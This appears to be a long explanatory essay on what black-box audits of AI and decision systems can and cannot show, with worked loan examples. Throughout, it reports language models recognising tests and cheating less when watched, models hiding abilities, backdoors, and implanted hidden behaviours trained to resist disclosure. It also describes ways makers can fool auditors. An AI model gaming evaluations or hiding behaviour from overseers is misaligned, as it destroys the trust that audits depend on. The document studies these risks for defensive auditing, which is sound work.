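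Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint from February, studies this problem mathematically. Write $\varepsilon$ for how often the troublesome cases occur in testing, $\delta$ for how often they occur in use, and $L$ for how much worse the system does on them, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who draws cases at random from the test conditions needs about

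$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3}{0.0001} = 30{,}000$$

queries to have a 95% chance of meeting even one troublesome case. This is the rule of three turned round. If the tester runs only 1,000 queries, the chance of meeting none is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%.

Suppose the auditor knows that the system is either a safe one that never fails or an unsafe one that fails in exactly the troublesome cases. Its risk at the new branch is then either 0 or 0.2, and after 1,000 clean queries she can't tell which. If she reports one of these values and the other is correct, she is wrong by 0.2. Her best compromise after a clean run is to report about 0.095, which makes her average error about 0.095 for either system.

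Srivastava proves a general limit. Whatever method the tester uses to turn the results into an estimate, her expected error in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{4} \times 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.045$$

That is 4.5 percentage points of all applicants at the branch. The auditor's best compromise is about twice as bad. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum.

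The theorem assumes that the safe and unsafe systems behave identically except on the troublesome cases, and that the tester sees only outputs and has no information about the conditions of use. It also makes one assumption in the tester's favor, that a single troublesome case is enough to tell her which system she has. Srivastava says that these are worst cases and don't show that typical trained models behave this way. But his own example is an ordinary situation, in which a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather may belong to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

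The preprint has a single author, and one of its proofs includes a failed calculation followed by its correction. According to the text, the formula in the extension to partly distinguishable systems matches an earlier theorem in a special case, but the formula gives zero there. The limit for random queries is safer to rely on because its proof uses standard steps and the calculation with two systems agrees with it.

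### Testers who know where to look

Auditors don't have to pick cases at random. Srivastava has a separate theorem for testers who choose each query after seeing the previous answers, but its limit is much weaker:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon) = \frac{0.0001 \times 1}{4} \times 0.9 \approx 0.00002$$

This limit is about 2,000 times smaller than the one for random queries, because it contains the frequency in testing, $\varepsilon$, rather than the frequency in use, $\delta$. The proof scatters the failures evenly over all possible inputs so that no clever choice of queries would help. But failures scattered like this are on average just as rare in use as in testing, so the theorem alone can't produce the gap between the two frequencies. Srivastava acknowledges this, and restores the gap only by assuming that whoever supplies the inputs in use holds a cryptographic secret that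 the tester can't guess. He claims in his abstract that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such systems, but for testers who choose their own cases, that claim depends on the assumption of a secret.

Ordinary failures tend to cluster. All the applicants who are denied loans because of the combined penalty live in area B and have temporary contracts, so a tester who starts from one complaint can find the problem in a handful of queries. Srivastava lists several methods for detecting hidden faults by using such patterns, including similarities among failing inputs. He leaves open how much better a tester can do when failures aren't scattered in the worst possible way.

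Knowing who will use the system helps even more. If the lender tells the auditor about the new branch, she needs only 14 random applicants from there for a 95% chance of including one whom the penalty affects, compared with 30,000 from the old test data. Reweighting the old results to match the branch would be a poor substitute, because a sample of 1,000 probably contains nobody affected by the penalty.

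The rule of three doesn't apply to a targeted search, however. If the auditor tries 3,000 applicants she considers likely to be harmed and finds nothing wrong, she still can't infer a failure rate for the branch, because she didn't draw them at random from it.

### Which differences matter

No test matches the conditions of use exactly. For example, the auditor will run it on a different day from any real decision, which usually doesn't matter. She needs a way to tell which differences matter.

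*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, July 2026) approaches this through a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Goodman defined "grue" to cover anything that is green if first examined before a certain date, and blue if not. Until that date, every examined emerald is also grue, so the observations fit both descriptions. But if all emeralds are grue, any first examined from that date on will be blue. Similarly, the income system and the postcode system gave the same decisions for all 1,000 past applicants but different decisions for the first one in area B with a high income.

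An inference from observed to unobserved cases is projectible if there is good reason to make it. Reynolds holds that this is a property of one particular inference, not of a test or a system. The same result can support a claim about more cases of the same kind and say almost nothing about a different task. His method is to describe the test and the intended use under five headings and look for mismatches. For the loan system they might look like this:

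| | In the test | In use | What could defeat the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model, a cut-off score and a clerk who can overrule it | The clerk overrules good decisions |
| Population | Last year's applicants | Applicants at a new branch | More people have temporary contracts |
| Conditions | Complete, checked files | Files typed in a hurry | The system treats a blank income as zero |
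| Outcome | The decision ignores the address | The decision is fair | The decision uses the branch instead |
| Period | The January version | The June version | Retraining changed the rule |

A result may still carry over despite a mismatch between the test and the intended use, but that claim needs evidence. Reynolds describes several sources: sampling directly from the intended use, deliberately varying a suspicious feature, background knowledge about which differences tend to matter, and repeating the test in a new place or period. For instance, the auditor could blank out some incomes and see how the system responds. She can dismiss the day of the week without a test only because she has reason to think that the system ignores it.

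Reynolds gives three possible verdicts where Cen and Alur give two. In his invented example, a law firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of legal memos that software drafts and lawyers then check. The claim that a kind of memo meets this standard is supported if the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is below 3%, defeated if the lower limit is above 3%, and otherwise unresolved. One kind of memo has one defect in 200, with an upper limit of 2.35%, so the firm may rely on it. When the software's search results include irrelevant cases, the same kind has two defects in 200, which raises the upper limit to 3.11% and leaves the claim unresolved. Another kind has 18 defects in 200, and the claim is defeated. The third verdict avoids calling weak evidence a pass or a fail, but the firm still needs a presumption to decide what to do while a claim is unresolved.

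### Two sound results that don't combine

People often draw conclusions about a whole system by combining separate studies of its parts. Reynolds argues that combining them can be unsound even when each study is sound.

Separate studies can each report good results without testing every step that affects the final output. In one example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given all the relevant materials. In a separate study, lawyers who check drafts from a research tool catch 99% of invented citations. These results don't establish that the final memos are reliable, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the tool misses a controlling precedent in 20% of its searches, a fifth of the memos could have a serious defect without contradicting either result.

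Reynolds cites a similar case involving real products. Magesh and colleagues found that sellers of legal research tools had advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools draw on trusted databases. In their tests, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The database was only one component, and nobody had shown that its reliability made the answers reliable.

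A subtler failure can occur even when two studies use the same systems, cases and definitions. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of defective drafts. These invented figures fit both findings, with 1,000 drafts from each system:

| | Defective drafts | Caught by lawyers | Left in final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
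| High-scoring system | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Low-scoring system | 450 | 430 | 20 |
| Both | 500 | 450 | 50 |

Applying the 90% catch rate to the high-scoring system predicts five defective memos, but there are 30, more than the low-scoring system leaves. This could happen if the better system mostly omits precedents, which are hard to notice, while the worse one mostly invents citations, which are easy to check. Reynolds expresses the problem in terms of probabilities. Let $B$ be the benchmark score, $D$ whether the draft is defective, and $Z$ whether the final memo is. Then

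$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d,\, B)\; P(D=d \mid B)$$

The second study measured $P(Z \mid D)$, which leaves out the score. Substituting it is safe if the score doesn't help predict the lawyers' success once the state of the draft is known. In the table, the score helps a great deal even among drafts in the same state.

Reynolds concedes that existing theories of test validity can already accommodate all this. His examples show that chains can fail, but not how often. Still, the practical advice is good. The firm can avoid the chain by sampling its own requests and counting defects in the finished memos, without making any claim about the model's general legal ability. An employer with a hiring tool could do much the same if it has a way to recognise a wrong decision.

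### New versions

A result can also go out of date. If the auditor's 3,000 clean runs used the January version and the lender retrains the model in June, she has no runs on the new version. If she then tests it on 100 new random applications and finds no failures, the rule of three puts the new version's failure rate below 3%. If she added the old runs to get back to 0.1%, she would be assuming that retraining changed nothing important, which is what she needs to find out. In Reynolds's example, every claim about a later version, even one with the same product name, stays unresolved until someone tests that version.

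Even if the model stays the same, a new cut-off score, a different instruction to a language model, or an updated database can change the system's decisions.

An unchanged average score after an update is weak evidence that a system still handles individual cases the same way. Reynolds reports an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions and compared models' scores before and after. In the median comparison, scores on individual questions changed by an average of 6.8 percentage points, up or down, but the average score changed by only 0.7 points because gains on some questions mostly cancelled losses on others. The experiment didn't involve updates, but an update could produce the same pattern, so anyone comparing two versions should keep the result for each case as well as the average.

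Repeated testing also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month for a year, each version fails in 0.1% of cases, and the auditor runs 3,000 fresh cases on each. Any one version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the twelve shows none is about 46%. The developer could then advertise that version. Reusing the same 3,000 cases would take less work but would be riskier, since the developer may have adjusted the system to pass them. Cen and Alur list both problems as limits of their approach.

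The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, although the duties for these systems don't apply yet. New York's hiring law instead requires a bias audit within the year before a tool's use, so a tool could apparently change the day after its audit and still satisfy that limit. Williams proposes that computer scientists maintain benchmarks for legal AI so that courts don't have to rely on one-off studies. Reynolds suggests that an organisation either retest after changes it has named in advance or freeze the version it tested. Freezing keeps the old result relevant for longer, but it also preserves every fault the test missed, and the applicants can still change.

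## Systems that behave differently when tested

Anyone who uses test results to predict real decisions assumes that the auditor tested the system people actually use, and that it treated her cases like anyone else's. But the maker can tune the system to tests it knows about, or show the auditor a different system. A model can also recognise tests and respond differently without anyone having intended it. A larger sample would eventually catch a rare failure, but these problems can persist however many cases of the same kind the auditor runs.

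### Tuning to known tests

Suppose a regulator publishes the 50 matched pairs it uses to check whether lending systems respond to an applicant's area. A lender can keep retraining its system until it passes all 50. This is an improvement if retraining removes the effect of area for every applicant, but the 50 pairs can no longer show whether that has happened.

The lender doesn't have to train on the pairs. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes "soft manipulation", in which a developer chooses a convenient model from the many it could have used. Suppose the lender trains 20 equally accurate models, and each treats the two applicants differently in 5% of all possible pairs. Any one model has about an 8% chance of passing on all 50 of the regulator's pairs. If the models' failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. The lender can then deploy that model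 without editing it, and an auditor who reran the training code on the same data would get the same model and find nothing wrong. *Adversarial Multiplicity* suggests that developers register in advance how they will choose a model, so that an auditor with the code and data can check whether they followed the plan.

Auditors can also look for manipulation by comparing a system with what they would expect from an honest, competent one. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that this fails if the maker knows what the auditor expects. The maker can then pick a model that looks both fair and honest, if one exists.

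### A different system for the auditor

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

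A lender could do something similar by answering an auditor's queries from a different model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) argues that an auditor whose only source is the interface the maker provides for audits cannot detect a substitute that meets the standard, however many queries she sends. She needs a source outside that interface to compare the answers with.

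Passing an audit may require changing only a few answers. Suppose an auditor submits 500 applicants from each of two areas, and the standard allows a gap of 5 percentage points between their approval rates. The real system approves 60% in area A and 50% in area B. Approving 25 of the refused applicants from area B would reduce the gap to 5 points and change only 2.5% of all the answers.

The auditor can catch this if she already knows some of the real decisions, perhaps from applicants who showed her their letters, and the lender doesn't know which. If the lender alters $m$ of $n$ answers and she knows $k$ of the real ones, chosen at random, her chance of catching at least one alteration is about

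$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

This is a simple version of a formula in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026). With 20 known decisions her chance is about 40%, and with 120 it is about 95%. If the lender alters only refusals from area B, she would need 29 known refusals from there for the same 95% chance, because it has altered a tenth of them.

### Changing the model after the audit

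A lender can also answer every query honestly and then change the model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask what an auditor can still guarantee about the new model if it has to repeat the answers she has already seen. If it gave different answers, she could expose the change by rerunning her queries.

For example, a lender has 200 applicants from each of two areas, A and B, and approves everyone in area A. An auditor submits a random 100 of the area B applicants and sees 90 approvals. She accurately reports a gap of 10 percentage points. The lender then switches to a model that gives the same answers for those 100 but refuses the other 100. The approval rate in area B falls to 45%, and the gap grows to 55 points.

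Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would stay accurate after any such switch:

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}(h^*,S)} |\mu(h)-\hat{\mu}| \le \epsilon$$

Here $h^*$ is the audited model, $S$ is the set of cases the auditor submitted, and $\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)$ contains every model of the declared type that gives the same outputs as $h^*$ on those cases. The gap under model $h$ is $\mu(h)$, the auditor's estimate is $\hat{\mu}$, and $\epsilon$ is the error she will accept.

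How much an auditor can learn from test applicants depends heavily on the declared type of model. If she knows that the lender uses a single income cut-off for each area, she can use a binary search to find each cut-off to the nearest thousand euros, which leaves the lender almost no room to change anything. If the model could be of any type, she learns nothing from the answers about applicants she did not submit.

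Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that when a model can fit any set of decisions, no way of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The range of gaps open to the maker after the audit is

$$2 - (\text{share of group A queried} + \text{share of group B queried})$$

on a scale where the gap can run from −1 to 1. If the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the range is 1.8 out of a possible 2. Godinot and colleagues also measured this range for four common kinds of model on data about students, arrestees and incomes. Simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. On the student and income data, the most flexible models left almost the whole range open. One of the four kinds was gradient-boosted trees, which Rotterdam used for its fraud scores.

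These are worst cases, because to use all of that freedom a lender would have to decide by area alone for everyone the auditor had not submitted, which would usually be bad business. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor never submits new cases. A second random sample after the switch would show the larger gap, unless the lender knew the sample was coming.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this awareness had risen during an experimental part of the training of OpenAI's model o3. They measured it by how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. That rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

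*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up that OpenAI published in March 2026, reports that this part of the training rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks and included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero throughout. On the alignment tests that the researchers examined closely, the model reasoned more about who might be checking but did not behave better overall.

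There is some evidence that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Hobbhahn also asks how far to trust the roughly 80% of samples that don't mention a test, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

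*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a November 2026 blog post by peralice, reports a test close to a matched pair. In it, peralice gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its results as very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

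Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only roughly, so awareness may not explain the whole difference. Still, an auditor can't assume that real behaviour is worse than test results suggest.

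Other figures from 2026 count different things:

- Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reported. Another Forkast article gives 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, so newer models don't always have higher rates.
- Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post complains that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.
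- Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measures what models can recognise when someone asks, which is probably more than they notice unprompted, and it does not measure whether they act on it.

A low rate of remarks about testing is not necessarily reassuring. In one test in OpenAI's follow-up, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the experimental training and the model's release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI had not yet found out whether the model had learned to behave well or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

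### What this means for loans and job applications

These studies mostly test whether general-purpose models deceive, cheat or ignore warnings, so their percentages are of little use for judging lending or hiring systems. A model can recognise a test only if something in its input reveals the test. The invented loan system receives four facts about an applicant, so it will give an invented applicant the same score as a real one with the same four facts. Most systems that score people from a table of numbers work this way, unless the maker adds a rule for detecting tests, as Volkswagen did.

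A language model that reads whole applications has much more information that could reveal a test. An employer whose tool uses one should therefore worry about obvious tests, such as the same CV submitted under four names in a single request. But careful design can help, since the models hardly ever described Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings as fairness tests.

An auditor could also copy peralice's method and submit each application with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. If the decisions differ, the system is sensitive to being tested. If they don't, testing may not affect its decisions, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

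### Showing that a system cannot do something

Mahran's October 2026 preprint, *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a general limit from this kind of asymmetry. Behaviour can show that a system draws a particular distinction, but it cannot show that the system does not draw that distinction unless the system cooperates.

In Mahran's example, a judge sends models worked solutions to problems. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a digit from 0 to 9 as its answer. The judge reads only the digit, and a model must reply with a solution that has the same one. One model notices flawed reasoning but always replies with valid reasoning and the right digit. Another can't tell valid reasoning from flawed and gives exactly the same replies, so nothing in their behaviour distinguishes the two. But a model that misreads 8 as 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in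 whether the answer is 8 or 3, so the judge will catch it on one of them.

A judge who also read the reasoning could learn more from a willing model. Such a model could prove that it notices flaws by sending back the flawed cases, since a system can't reliably act on a distinction it doesn't draw. An unwilling model could notice the flaws and carry on as before, which would make it look just like a model that can't see them.

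The proof depends on strong assumptions. To hide an ability perfectly, a model must know how a less able system would behave and imitate it exactly. Mahran accepts that real models may not do this, and in some experiments prompting or further training has recovered abilities that researchers had trained models to hide. The judge is certain to catch a shortfall only if she tries both of the cases that the model confuses and the model doesn't remember earlier cases. Randomness also weakens the result, because a model whose replies vary by chance can pass both cases up to a quarter of the time without being able to tell them apart. Trying each case five times cuts this to less than 0.1%.

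Mahran also counts copying as drawing a distinction. By this standard, a language model that can repeat its input distinguishes every input from every other, even if it understands none of them. This makes the theory less informative about competence.

The limit matters less for most audits of decisions than for checking a maker's claim that its model can't do something, such as a hiring model that supposedly can't infer race from a CV. A lender's policy may forbid decisions that depend on where applicants live, but it doesn't require a model that can't tell addresses apart. An auditor can estimate how often the address changes a decision, provided that the system treats her test cases as it treats real ones.

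### Checking the system in use

Mahran proves that if an evaluator checks sources of evidence against each other, a model that controls one of them can hide only what all the others miss. Auditors can apply the same idea to a system's maker by collecting evidence that the maker doesn't control.

The most direct way to detect such a system is to send unannounced queries through the ordinary service and compare the answers with those from the audit interface. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in this way. The method is easy to use with a public chatbot but harder with a lender, because submitting invented applicants may be illegal for anyone except a regulator with the authority to do so. Real applicants could volunteer their own cases instead.

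Logs of real decisions show what the system did when nobody was testing it, but they rarely contain matched pairs, and the system's maker usually supplies the logs. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can select a sample that looks representative and meets a fairness standard even when its full data violate that standard. It recommends that auditors not let the company choose the sample, keep access to the full data where possible, and use large samples, which leave less room for undetectable manipulation. Auditors can also check some log entries against applicants' letters.

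Keeping test cases secret prevents a maker from tuning its system to them, but a maker that can see the queries learns the cases the first time an auditor uses them, so the auditor has to keep replacing them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* proposes a protocol that stops the maker from tailoring altered answers to the cases in the audit. For language models, the cases must also look real. Anthropic now bases some tests on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, but still thinks its models may recognise tests more often than it can measure. OpenAI found that models can recognise even tests built from real conversations if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent, and that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next.

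An auditor can guard against a switch of models by recording a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the lender's system logs the same code with every decision, she can check that the audited model made them. She still needs someone independent to confirm that the logged code comes from the model that is actually running, and she needs similar records for the cut-off score and the other rules used with the model. A matching code cannot reveal a model that recognises tests, because the same file produces its behaviour both in tests and in ordinary use.

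## What access beyond inputs and outputs adds

To check the hash of a model file, an auditor needs more from the lender than answers to her queries. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur hold that it is the minimum and that an auditor should get more when her question requires it. Both teams accept that queries are useful but sometimes insufficient, so they differ mainly on how much access an auditor should get by default. The default matters because owners have little reason to offer more than they must.

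### Why queries may not be enough

With black-box access, an auditor has to guess which inputs will reveal a fault. Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are triggers planted in training that make a model misbehave. If a dishonest engineer had trained the loan system to approve anyone with an income of exactly €31,417, matched pairs and a halving search would both probably miss that number.

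Queries also show only the combined effect of a system's parts. Suppose a language model rates applications from area B much lower, and a separate filter corrects most of the ratings. The auditor sees a small gap, but she can't tell that the model has a large fault or that its effect will return if the lender removes the filter.

Results can also mislead because they depend on which inputs the auditor chose. For example, a sample of only permanent staff hides the loan system's penalty. Casper and colleagues worry that poor audits do harm by giving the public false confidence in a system.

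They also distrust explanations built from queries alone, because many counterfactual explanation methods don't reliably identify which inputs caused the output. This criticism is weaker against well-controlled matched pairs, though even those don't reveal how the system reasons.

### What the model's internals can show

White-box access lets an auditor calculate a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. A program can follow the gradient towards inputs that make the system fail. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both released in 2023, began as white-box attacks on a model with public weights.

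Gradients have blind spots too. Treating the loan system's yes-or-no facts as numbers, the gradient of its score is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}=1,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial Y}=2,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial B}=-10T,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial T}=-10B$$

For the second applicant, who lives in area A and has a permanent contract, $B$ and $T$ are both zero, so the last two rates are also zero. An auditor who looked only at his gradient would miss the combined penalty, as she would if she changed one fact at a time.

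Access to a system's internals can also provide evidence that it lacks an ability, which behaviour alone cannot prove if the system may be hiding the ability. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If no classifier can identify a user's stated politics from the model's activations, the model is unlikely to treat conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor could run the same test on a hiring model, using applicants' race. However, a classifier might fail only because it is too simple, and one that succeeds would show that the activations contain information about race, but not that the decision uses it.

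An auditor with white-box access can also train the model a little further. This sometimes restores harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove, a bigger concern with general-purpose models than with loan systems.

### What one document could settle

For many questions about the loan system, the quickest answer would come from the lender's files:

| Question | What queries can show | What would settle it |
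|---|---|---|
| Can an applicant's name affect the score? | No effect in the cases tried | The list of inputs, which does not include names |
| Whom does living in area B count against? | People with temporary contracts, after 24 well-chosen queries | The scoring code and its learned numbers |
| Do points for years at an address ever run out? | Not up to the longest time tried | The same code |
| How many people did the penalty refuse last year? | An estimate, from a random sample of applications | The code and last year's applications together |
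| Where did the penalty come from? | Nothing | The old loans, and records of who chose the inputs |

As with the postcode system, a list of inputs would be enough for an auditor to challenge the use of an applicant's area. But even with the code, an auditor couldn't tell whether the penalty was justified without knowing how often people in area B with temporary contracts repay, and the lender may have refused too many of them to find out.

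Documents can be wrong or out of date, and queries are a good way to check them. If the documented list of inputs leaves out the area but changing the area changes a decision, either the list is incomplete or some other part of the system uses the address.

Casper and colleagues describe further uses for such material. If an auditor learns that an unrepresentative group produced a company's training data, she knows which biases to look for. She can also use the results of the developer's own tests to avoid repeating work. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive content that others had overlooked.

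Owners object that auditors might leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with this problem. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's programs there. The auditor could first write those programs using a mock copy of the model. The developer can also let the auditor work in a secure room, much as nuclear sites admit international inspectors. Confidentiality rules already bind financial auditors, and a developer's own staff may be a bigger risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

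### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur compare access to the trained model with access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's "skeleton", meaning its structure without the learned numbers. Only access to the trained model lets an auditor examine the model that people will face. The same data and procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor with all the training files might still not know how the trained model treats people.

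Black-box access also has practical advantages. A regulator could run one set of matched pairs on every lender in the country, whatever kind of model each uses, and run it again after retraining. White-box methods often need adapting to each model and require more expertise. Auditors can use queries to test a system before anyone uses it, and queries expose less of the owner's technology and data than white-box access does. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

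Cen and Alur would give auditors access beyond inputs and outputs when the question requires it. Queries cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and much of American law considers intent. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that choice. Treating an audit as a hypothesis test helps because an auditor who has stated exactly what she must show can work out which evidence she lacks.

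Cen and Alur overstate their case when they say that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice. An owner can answer the auditor's queries with a different model from the one in use, and some models detect when they are being tested. Cen and Alur list manipulation as a problem for future work, but it weakens the case for relying on queries whenever the owner has a motive to cheat.

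Diakopoulos recommends matching access to the scope of the audit. An auditor needs a language model's weights to find out whether further training would remove its safeguards. The auditor may also need access from more than one company, because many organisations build their systems on somebody else's model. This approach seems right, and it supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access more often than it might appear to. Queries and a representative set of applicants are enough for an auditor who only has to compare outcomes for two groups, but usually not for one who has to establish why the outcomes differ or who is responsible.

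### A contest between auditing tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much different tools help an auditor find a fault she does not know about in advance. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to disclose its behaviour, using one of two methods.

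The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a version and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a separate model judged any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each version with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

Some tools allowed unusual forms of input. The investigator could write the first words of the model's answer, give the model raw text to continue, or make it write the user's next message. Other tools used Petri, an automated auditing program that turns short descriptions of situations into long conversations with the model. The investigator could read summaries of the 50 conversations that Petri had rated most worrying.

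| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Summaries from Petri's default situations | 30.9 |
| Unusual inputs that the investigator wrote itself | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Many varied unusual inputs that another model wrote | 51.6 to 58.0 |
| A white-box tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The biggest improvement came from varied inputs. The same three kinds of input hardly helped when the investigator had to write them itself, partly because it seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue raw text, it never did. One version of the model praised Anthropic researchers' work but treated everyone else normally, and ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the tool made the model write users' messages, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the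 behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained less strongly against confessing.

The result for Petri is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of the 14 behaviours accounts for about seven percentage points of the total, more than the gap between Petri and ordinary chat. With Petri's summaries, the number of successful runs out of 64 rose from 17 to 41 for one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, and fell from 60 to 37 for another, concern for animals. Petri's default situations mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, so they covered few of these behaviours, and investigators who read the summaries asked fewer questions of their own.

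White-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest versions, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The best black-box tool reached 86.6% on those versions. On versions with the stronger training, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. Some of them supplied good clues that the investigator could not use. For example, one tool highlighted features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

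These results are evidence against the idea that deeper access automatically helps investigators find more. They don't refute Casper and colleagues, because a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, now an old and fairly small model, might use the same clues better. Success also depended heavily on the training method. The average across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of versions to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a real system whose fault developed by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones.

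The contest also gave no investigator access to the training material, which would have helped most. For half the versions, this material consisted largely of documents describing the hidden behaviour. Real developers rarely have files that describe a fault so plainly, but training data can still provide strong clues. In an earlier contest with human auditors, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

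Any agreement with an owner needs to define "black-box" carefully. The most successful tools in the contest only submitted text and read the replies, but they needed control over the exact text the model received, which many chat services don't allow.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which people can read directly, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation produced by a second, simpler model must be wrong in some cases, because a simpler model that always matched the original could replace it. She also found that, contrary to common belief, interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so, on tables of meaningful facts such as loan or court records, once analysts have prepared the data well.

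One of her examples is a rule that predicts whether an arrested person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial tool that ProPublica investigated. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object without running a test.

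The usual objection is that interpretable models cannot replace opaque ones everywhere. Nobody has a short rule for reading an X-ray or a job application letter as well as a large neural network does, and Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data in tables. Even with such data, models that combine hundreds of decision trees sometimes do slightly better than an interpretable one, and a small improvement can be worth a lot to a bank with a million customers. Rudin's more modest proposal answers this objection fairly well. It would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be, so that others can judge whether the gain is worth the opacity.

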